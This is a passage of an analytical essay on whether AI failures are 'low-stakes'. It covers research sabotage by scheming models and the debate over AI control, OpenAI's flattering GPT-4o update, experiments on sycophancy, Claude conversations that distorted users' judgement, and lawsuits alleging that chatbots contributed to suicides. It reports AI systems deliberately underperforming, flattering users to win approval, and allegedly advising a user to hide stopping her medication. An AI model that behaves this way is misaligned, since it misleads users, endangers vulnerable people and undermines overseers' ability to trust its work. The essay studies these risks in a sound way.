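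So the low estimate depends mainly on evidence about the model's aims. That evidence is fairly broad, but if it were wrong, the remaining defences against this threat would be weak by Anthropic's own ratings. The company has since become less confident about alignment risks in general. Its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and cites recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This change is not a finding about safety research specifically.

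Harm to ordinary users is outside the scope of these reports unless it contributes to a catastrophe. The 2025 report explicitly excludes sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. The report on Opus 4.6 does cover "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", so unintended harm can be in scope. The verdict of very low risk therefore does not measure how much the models harm the people who chat with them.

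The pathway for safety research concerns deliberate underperformance, although innocent mistakes are also in scope. Anthropic's strongest reason for reassurance does not rule out accidentally bad research, because a model without harmful aims can still be wrong.

### Wentworth's objection

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that accidentally bad research is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate sabotage. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that most existential risk comes from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the first very useful AI systems will be much weaker. He expects their most important job to be helping work out how to align superintelligence. The danger he sees is that they produce "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the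 answer, so a company could believe it has solved the problem, go ahead, and discover the mistake too late.

Nobody in this story intends harm. In one variant, the AI is sycophantic and finds clever arguments for the research team's favourite ideas. In another, someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it is not scheming (secretly working against its developers), but the AI's research is still wrong. Wentworth accepts a 2–20% chance that early systems scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the risk is elsewhere.

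In a later comment, Wentworth says he expects slop to be worst where work is hardest to check, because evaluators in those fields have consistent, predictable biases. An answer that appeals to those biases can outscore a better one, so training by reward favours it. The same AI might then produce real breakthroughs in mathematics, where people can verify a proof, but slop in alignment research.

Some early evidence suggests that AI-run research can be complete without being good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

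### Replies from control researchers

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control fairly. He was unconvinced that control should therefore get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early AI systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research was "quite robustly good for reducing AI risk". He pointed out that getting useful research out of a scheming AI is part of control. He and his colleagues had mostly studied concentrated catastrophes because they were technically simpler, and they hoped to do more on research sabotage. He welcomed work on getting good research from AI systems that aren't scheming, but considered it a separate problem that probably needs different techniques.

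Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had really argued the central point. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post assumed a 10% risk from scheming by early systems and a 99% risk from superintelligence, and concluded that both control and alignment deserve billions of dollars, since people have to survive both stages. But his numbers also support Wentworth's priorities. With these risks, the chance of surviving both stages is 0.9%. Halving the first risk raises this to 0.95%, while reducing the second from 99% to 98% doubles it to 1.8%. Someone who puts the second risk at 20% would find control much more valuable.

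Greenblatt and Wentworth also disagree about which research people need from AI. Greenblatt gives high priority to unsabotaged safety research that is fairly easy to check and low priority to confusing conceptual work. He thinks the conceptual work would help substantially, but that a minimal plan could succeed without it. If he is right, developers can concentrate on research in which reviewers can notice both sabotage and slop. Wentworth thinks aligning superintelligence depends on answers nobody can easily verify, in which case catching every saboteur would still leave the main problem unsolved.

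This seems to be the strongest part of Wentworth's objection. His claim that slop is more likely than sabotage is much less certain, because no one has a good estimate of how often future systems will scheme.

### What depends on intent

The detection arithmetic is the same whether or not the extra errors are deliberate, because it only involves counting errors. But what overseers should do about the errors depends on whether they are deliberate. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between harms from misdirected competence, where an AI system is dangerous because it is highly capable at something, and harms from incompetence, where it is dangerous because it does something badly.

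Making a system more capable should help if its research is bad because it is incompetent, but could let it do more damage if it is hostile. Jha and colleagues warn that the remedy for one kind of harm can worsen the other. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up would reduce errors, but could also make a misaligned model more effective unless developers added specific countermeasures. They leave open how large this effect is and suggest measuring it.

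Honest errors should be most common where the work is difficult, while a saboteur could concentrate errors in the work that matters most. An average error rate may therefore be a reasonable guide to the damage from honest mistakes but not from sabotage.

Slop doesn't fit neatly into either deliberate sabotage or simple lack of ability. If training has rewarded a system for appealing to its reviewers' biases, it has become competent at the wrong thing, even though it has no wish to harm anyone. Making it more capable could make its bad research more convincing. So overseers who have ruled out hostility still can't assume that the next model will solve the problem. They have to check its apparent improvement against evidence that doesn't depend on the same reviewers, such as a replication of the experiment.

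### The five conditions applied

Deliberate sabotage clearly meets the first condition, because a well-behaved system would have done better work. Slop usually meets it too, except when the research fails because the problem is beyond any system developers could currently train. Retraining can't correct that, and the sensible response is not to rely on the result.

Most individual research tasks meet the condition that no small number of outputs can do unacceptable damage. Anthropic tries not to depend heavily on any one experiment or line of research, and it investigates findings more thoroughly the more it relies on them. A company that released a powerful model based on a single result would violate this condition, even if the rest of its research was low-stakes.

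The most doubtful of the five conditions is that reviewers can tell better work from worse, and it can fail even if no one intends harm. Whether it holds depends on the research. Reviewers can rerun code and repeat many experiments, and statistics can reveal a problem that no single review would. For conceptual work, reviewers may share a blind spot, and then more reviews only add confidence in the wrong answer.

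Errors are easier to correct in time here than in the attack on Hugging Face. People can repeat a flawed experiment, and little is lost if they do so before anyone acts on the results. The deadline for correction is therefore when a company relies on the research to train, release or trust a new system. The company can delay this step to give overseers time to collect the hundreds or thousands of reviews they need. Once a badly misaligned successor has wide permissions, correction may come too late.

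The company doing the research is also well placed to make the correction. But if it waits, it loses time while its competitors continue, and it can easily explain away an excessive error rate when nobody can prove the cause. The company would decide for itself whether to wait, although most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in the decision.

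## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training that rewards an AI system for appealing to its reviewers can also go wrong in released products, where the reviewers are users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Nothing suggests that the model had hidden aims. Most of the bad replies probably did little harm individually, users could see the pattern, and OpenAI had an older version to restore. The episode fits Christiano's low-stakes setting about as well as a social harm can. One complication is that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, which helped cause the fault.

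### Testing, release and withdrawal

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with details of the training and testing.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

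Before release, the company ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users given the new version liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff called this version HH and that users were more likely to come back to it daily than to the other candidate versions.

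Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's experts objected. According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, describe a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, HH, too eager to validate users, and staff set up a Slack channel about it. In both accounts, the company released the update because its test users had responded well. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought this decision was OpenAI's biggest mistake.

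OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the old version was back everywhere after about five.

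That is much faster than the nine days OpenAI took to start correcting the agents that attacked Hugging Face. With GPT-4o, the people affected could see the fault, knew whose product it was and could complain in public.

### How many people the update reached

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. The update was fully in place for at most four days, from Friday to Tuesday. Total exposure would be 2 billion user-days if every weekly user had opened ChatGPT on each of those days, or about 290 million if each used it only one day a week, spread evenly. The real figure should be between these, assuming nearly everyone used the default model.

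Another way to estimate exposure is to count messages. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for mid-2025, when ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users. At the same rate per person, 500 million users would have sent about 1.8 billion messages a day, or some 7 billion in four days.

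These figures measure use of the model, and harm could have occurred in a tiny or a substantial part of that use. Many people were asking for things that leave little room for flattery. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while self-expression was a relatively small share. The totals also count a day on which ChatGPT praised a silly business plan the same as a day on which it encouraged someone to act in a rage. OpenAI says the update sometimes fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes replies that endorsed harmful ideas. If a few replies did grave damage to someone, the episode was not low-stakes for that person.

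Christiano's regret bound gives little reassurance here, because three days at 1.8 billion messages a day amounts to over 5 billion decisions before the first correction. The episode was therefore low-stakes only if a typical reply did almost no damage.

The version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, dated from late March and was itself too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say these included GG. The company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI corrected the worst of the flattery within days, but a milder form lasted at least four months. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August.

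### How training on approval favoured flattery

OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of text and then on examples of ideal responses. After that, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

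Suppose a response's total score is

(1 − w) × Q + w × A

where Q is its quality according to the main reward signal, A is users' approval and w is the weight on approval. A candid reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The two are level when w is one third.

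These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals. They show how changing the weights can reverse what training rewards, even if every signal is as accurate as before. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened when its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Thumbs ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes mark down replies that correct their mistakes, and collecting more ratings does not average out this bias.

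The A/B test repeated the error because it measured whether users liked the new model, which OpenAI had just trained partly on what users like. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the replies were better. If OpenAI had kept the update and retrained the model on the next batch of thumbs ratings, the flattery might well have got worse, even though such retraining is supposed to make a low-stakes setting safe. OpenAI corrected the problem because the public complained and staff decided to believe the complaints over the test results.

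Test users liked a version that other people found ridiculous, which is a little puzzling. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Some of them were probing the model with absurd questions, which makes flattery obvious. Someone who asks about their own plans and gets an encouraging answer has less reason to be suspicious.

### Experiments on flattery and judgement

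In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in a conflict from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

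Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in ratings between the flattering and disapproving versions.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
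| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the reply's tone nor the belief that a person had written it made a significant difference to these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

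Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the same source again. According to Stanford's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants found both kinds of AI equally objective. A company training on these ratings would reward the replies that left people more certain and less willing to make amends, and it could not detect this problem from the ratings.

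The experiments had no neutral AI, so part of the difference may come from an AI's disapproval making people doubt themselves. This matters most in the third experiment. Readers had judged the Reddit posters to be in the wrong, but nobody knew who was to blame in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI. In one study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so this result does not contradict theirs, but it is a reason to suspect that the effect of flattery alone is smaller than it appears in the table.

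### The dispute over everyday decisions

The strongest evidence against a general alarm about flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a deliberately more flattering one, and some to no chatbot.

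The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between those leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The gap probably narrowed because the chatbot also supplied facts and considerations that people had overlooked, and these outweighed its bias.

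With the more flattering chatbot, most of this benefit disappeared, and people's choices were not significantly different from those of people who had no AI. The two research teams differ mainly in what they compare a flattering AI with. Conlon and Schwardmann ask whether people are better off with a flattering AI than with none, and in these tasks they generally seem to be. But to decide whether an output is faulty, we should compare it with that of a well-behaved AI, because a chatbot can be better than no advice and still be worse than it should be. Choosing investments also involves less of a person's self-image than a quarrel with a friend, so the results may not carry over to personal advice.

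It is also unclear how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar in two studies with 200 and 198 people. Participants rated an AI told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, but they did not rate openly sycophantic versions above the ordinary model. When simulated users pressed the AI to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Naveed and Fain detected no difference in how often participants changed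 their opinions, though with about 50 people per version they could easily have missed a modest one.

These results suggest that users penalise candour more consistently than they reward extra flattery. That would explain the backlash against HH, though not its success in the A/B test. In training, the penalty on candour alone pushes a model away from honest disagreement, even if users would eventually tire of praise.

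Critics have also questioned whether AI flatters more than people do. Cheng and colleagues had found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that online strangers are a poor stand-in for real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that any single human baseline is imperfect, but that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends would endorse users' actions at a rate closer to the AI's. Meng's objection bears more on how unusual AI flattery is than on whether it does harm.

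### What better raters could notice

A rater with no stake in the conversation should catch much of the flattery that users reward. Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed that something was off, and after the rollback the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. So for ordinary flattery, independent raters could probably restore the condition that reviewers can tell better outputs from worse.

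Warning users looks less promising. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the AI, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Lower trust could make users' ratings a better training signal, but only if people marked down flattering replies more than honest ones. The experiment didn't test this, because every participant talked to a flattering AI.

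Even an expert may miss flattery when looking at one reply. Naveed and Fain's tests included pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one of them, but either answer might look fair to a rater who has heard only one side. Comparing the two answers exposes the problem, and developers can make such comparisons routinely, for example by checking whether a model praises an essay more when the user claims to have written it.

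Some effects don't appear in the replies. In a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 1,364 people either talked regularly about personal matters with one of three kinds of AI or used none. Those with the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The measure was exploratory and the difference is small, so the result needs replication. But if the effect is real, even a skilled rater couldn't find it by judging single replies. The users wouldn't report it either, since they found the flattering AI more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it.

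A company could still detect such an effect by comparing groups of users. Detecting a difference of this size (0.2 standard deviations) with 80% power takes about 400 people per group, which is easy for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company would have to run the test for weeks and ask people about their lives as well as the product. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked ratings and usage. After the rollback, the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but not with flattery that makes them less satisfied with their friends while they stay satisfied with the chatbot.

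Effects that take years to appear would be harder still, because the model would change many times before the results were known. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

A company also has to be willing to act on what it finds. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Public ridicule had given OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw HH. A slow harm that users don't notice would create no such pressure, and the company might lose users by fixing it.

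## Crises and impaired judgement among chatbot users

A flattering reply that does most users little harm may be dangerous for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI estimates that well under 1% of ChatGPT's users are in such a state in a given week, but that is more than a million people. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that well under 1% of conversations could seriously distort a user's judgement. Families have sued chatbot makers over deaths. Whether harms like these are low-stakes depends largely on how much weight to give a death that hardly changes the average outcome.

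### OpenAI's estimates

In its post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show each of three signs of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
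|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week.

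These are counts of people in trouble, many of whom would presumably have been in the same state without ChatGPT, so they do not measure how many people it harmed. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT answered these people badly, and OpenAI did not publish that rate. It reported only that an update to GPT-5 had reduced answers that fell short of its guidelines, by an estimated 65% in real use for severe mental-health symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

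A 65% reduction in the rate of bad answers could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 0.05% of those is 1.25 million. Each percentage point of bad answers to these 1.25 million messages would mean about 12,500 bad answers a day.

The counts are also rough, and OpenAI warns that they may change significantly as its methods improve. False alarms are a particular problem when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people in a million are suicidal, and that a detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others, or about 500 people. The measured rate would be 0.095% when the true rate is 0.05%, and more than half the people flagged would not be suicidal. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The counts also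 miss people who tell ChatGPT nothing about their state.

Even specialists find the responses hard to judge. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. They still found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Reviewers who often disagree can detect a difference that large because their individual errors partly cancel out over hundreds of responses, but their judgements are less reliable for deciding what to do about a single conversation.

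### Distorted judgement in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain are listed as Anthropic researchers, and their co-authors come from outside the company. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's judgement in one of three ways:

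- In reality distortion, the user could come to believe something false. A severe example is a chatbot confirming that a government plot against the user is real.
- In value judgement distortion, the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it to rule on whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- In action distortion, the user lets the AI make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Some people asked for every message to a romantic interest and sent the text word for word.

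One AI model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates of severe potential were about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions.

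Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was roughly 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly discusses a troubled relationship.

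Chatbots most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, and they rarely made things up outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew over time. The other two kinds of distortion tended to stay at the same level while users kept returning for more verdicts or scripts.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. User approval can therefore be a poor training signal, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. These ratings applied to whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

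The rates of severe cases are less exact than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the rating model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is good agreement for most purposes, but a moderate case rated as severe would also count as within one level. Because severe cases are so rare, misrating even a small share of moderate cases as severe could raise the rate considerably. The first filter also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low.

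### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does afterwards. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, and of action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. These cases come from conversations with moderate or severe potential, not only from the severe ones.

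Some consequences were minor, such as a cancelled subscription, but some users ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Most users with distorted beliefs expressed no regret, and their conversations received better ratings than average. People who regretted a message they had sent gave worse ratings, so ratings can reveal only the mistakes that users recognise.

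Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. This seems right for regret, but reality distortion is harder to judge because the rating model had only the user's account of events. A user who says a colleague is persecuting them may be correct, and a user with a false belief may have held it before the chat. The 0.048% is better evidence that users acted on doubtful beliefs Claude had endorsed than that Claude caused those beliefs.

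### What an audit would find

A random 2% audit of 1.5 million conversations would cover 30,000 of them, which is enough to detect these harms despite their low rates.

| Severe potential for | Rate | Expected cases in a 2% audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 23 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 14 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 5 |

Even for the rarest kind, an audit has only about a 0.7% chance of containing no cases. Overseers could do better still by sampling conversations about relationships and health more heavily than those about software. A company with tens of millions of conversations a day could run such an audit daily.

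From the audit, the company would learn that it has a problem and roughly how large it is. The audit would do nothing for the other 1,100 or so people in conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, because nobody would have read theirs. That is tolerable when the harm is a mistaken belief about a quarrel, since the company can retrain the model and most of the people affected will have a chance to change their minds. But if an unread conversation ends in a death, retraining helps only later users.

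### The lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed one of the first lawsuits over a chatbot against Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on the company's chatbots and that the company had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the settlements still needed court approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. A settlement does not determine whether the chatbot caused the death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup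 Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, after revenue problems as well as lawsuits.

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025). A judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful-death cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases against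 OpenAI concern suicide, self-harm or damage to mental health.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

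OpenAI disputes its responsibility. It attributed the harm to Adam Raine, who died at 16, at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to favour emotional intimacy over safety, and that this should be treated like any other product defect.

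### Whose loss counts

One death among 800 million users is a very small loss on the scale of total utility used for Christiano's ρ. If the person loses fifty years of life, that averages about two seconds per user. A company that simply added up time could count the death as offset if ChatGPT answered each user two seconds faster, once.

Few people would trade a life for many small benefits. Some moral philosophers think the trade could be justified in principle if the benefits were large enough in total. Others deny that any number of trivial benefits can outweigh a life. A developer who calls a chatbot low-stakes because the average conversation goes well has in effect sided with the first group of philosophers, perhaps without noticing.

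The opposite rule would judge a chatbot only by what happens to the person it harms most. One avoidable death would make the chatbot unacceptable, however many people benefited. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid almost any product with hundreds of millions of users, including one that prevented more deaths than it caused.

A common compromise is to consider risks in advance. Each user gets some benefit and faces a tiny risk, and might reasonably accept both, as people do when they drive. This works best when everyone faces a similar risk, but here the risks are unequal. Suppose bad answers caused one extra death a week, always among the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The average weekly risk across all users would be 1 in 800 million, but the risk to this group would be 1 in 1.2 million, nearly 700 times as high. The people who gain most from a warm, agreeable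 chatbot may differ from those most at risk.

Some of the people allegedly harmed never used the chatbot, so they had not accepted a small risk in exchange for a useful product. According to police, Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, when she was 83. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). A related federal suit can proceed alongside the one in state court (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). OpenAI is also asking a court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

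The most reasonable measure of the stakes therefore seems to be the avoidable risk to each person affected, whether or not they use the chatbot. On this measure, a chatbot that writes clumsy love letters is in a low-stakes position even if it writes them for millions of people, but it is in a high-stakes position when it answers someone who is suicidal, psychotic or about to stop taking an essential medicine. A developer can't classify the product as a whole, and often can't know at the start of a conversation which position the chatbot is in.

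### Correction that comes too late

The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, illustrates the problem of latency, if her parents' allegations are true. She died in February 2026, and her parents sued that October. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication without a doctor's approval, advised her to hide this at a medical appointment, and dismissed her symptoms as they got worse. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* stresses that the allegations are unproven and that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

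Wan was using GPT-4o. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that versions of it were too agreeable, and had made GPT-5 the default in August. But GPT-4o remained available until 13 February 2026, the day after the medical examiner estimates she died. Replacing the default probably improved the average conversation a good deal, but it did not protect people who kept using GPT-4o, who may have included some of those most attached to it.

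Newer models may not have solved the problem either. Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15 in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. A lawsuit by his father, Charbel, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and, when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The family also said they went three months without information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices, according to The San Francisco Focal.

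That delay may affect whether anyone who can correct the system sees its effects. A chatbot company has the conversation but may never learn what the user did next, while relatives who know what happened may not know that a chatbot was involved. If only a lawsuit connects the conversation to what happened, the company may have answered millions of similar users in the meantime.

### Uncertain causes

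The strongest reply to the lawsuits is that nobody knows how many of these people would have died anyway. Suppose that, whatever ChatGPT did, 1 in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent would die within the week. That would be 120 deaths, each soon after a conversation about suicide and none caused by the chatbot. This rate is invented, but the true one is certainly not zero. Lawyers will also tend to choose the cases with the most damaging transcripts. The number of lawsuits is therefore not a reliable measure of how many deaths chatbots cause.

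Bad answers can cause real harm even when nobody can tell which deaths they caused. If they raised the risk in this example by a tenth, 12 more people would die each week. That increase would be hard to detect in a single week, because chance alone would make the weekly total vary by about 11. Over a year, there would be roughly 620 extra deaths against a chance variation of about 80. The harm would then be obvious to anyone who knew both the expected and actual number of deaths, but probably no company has either number.

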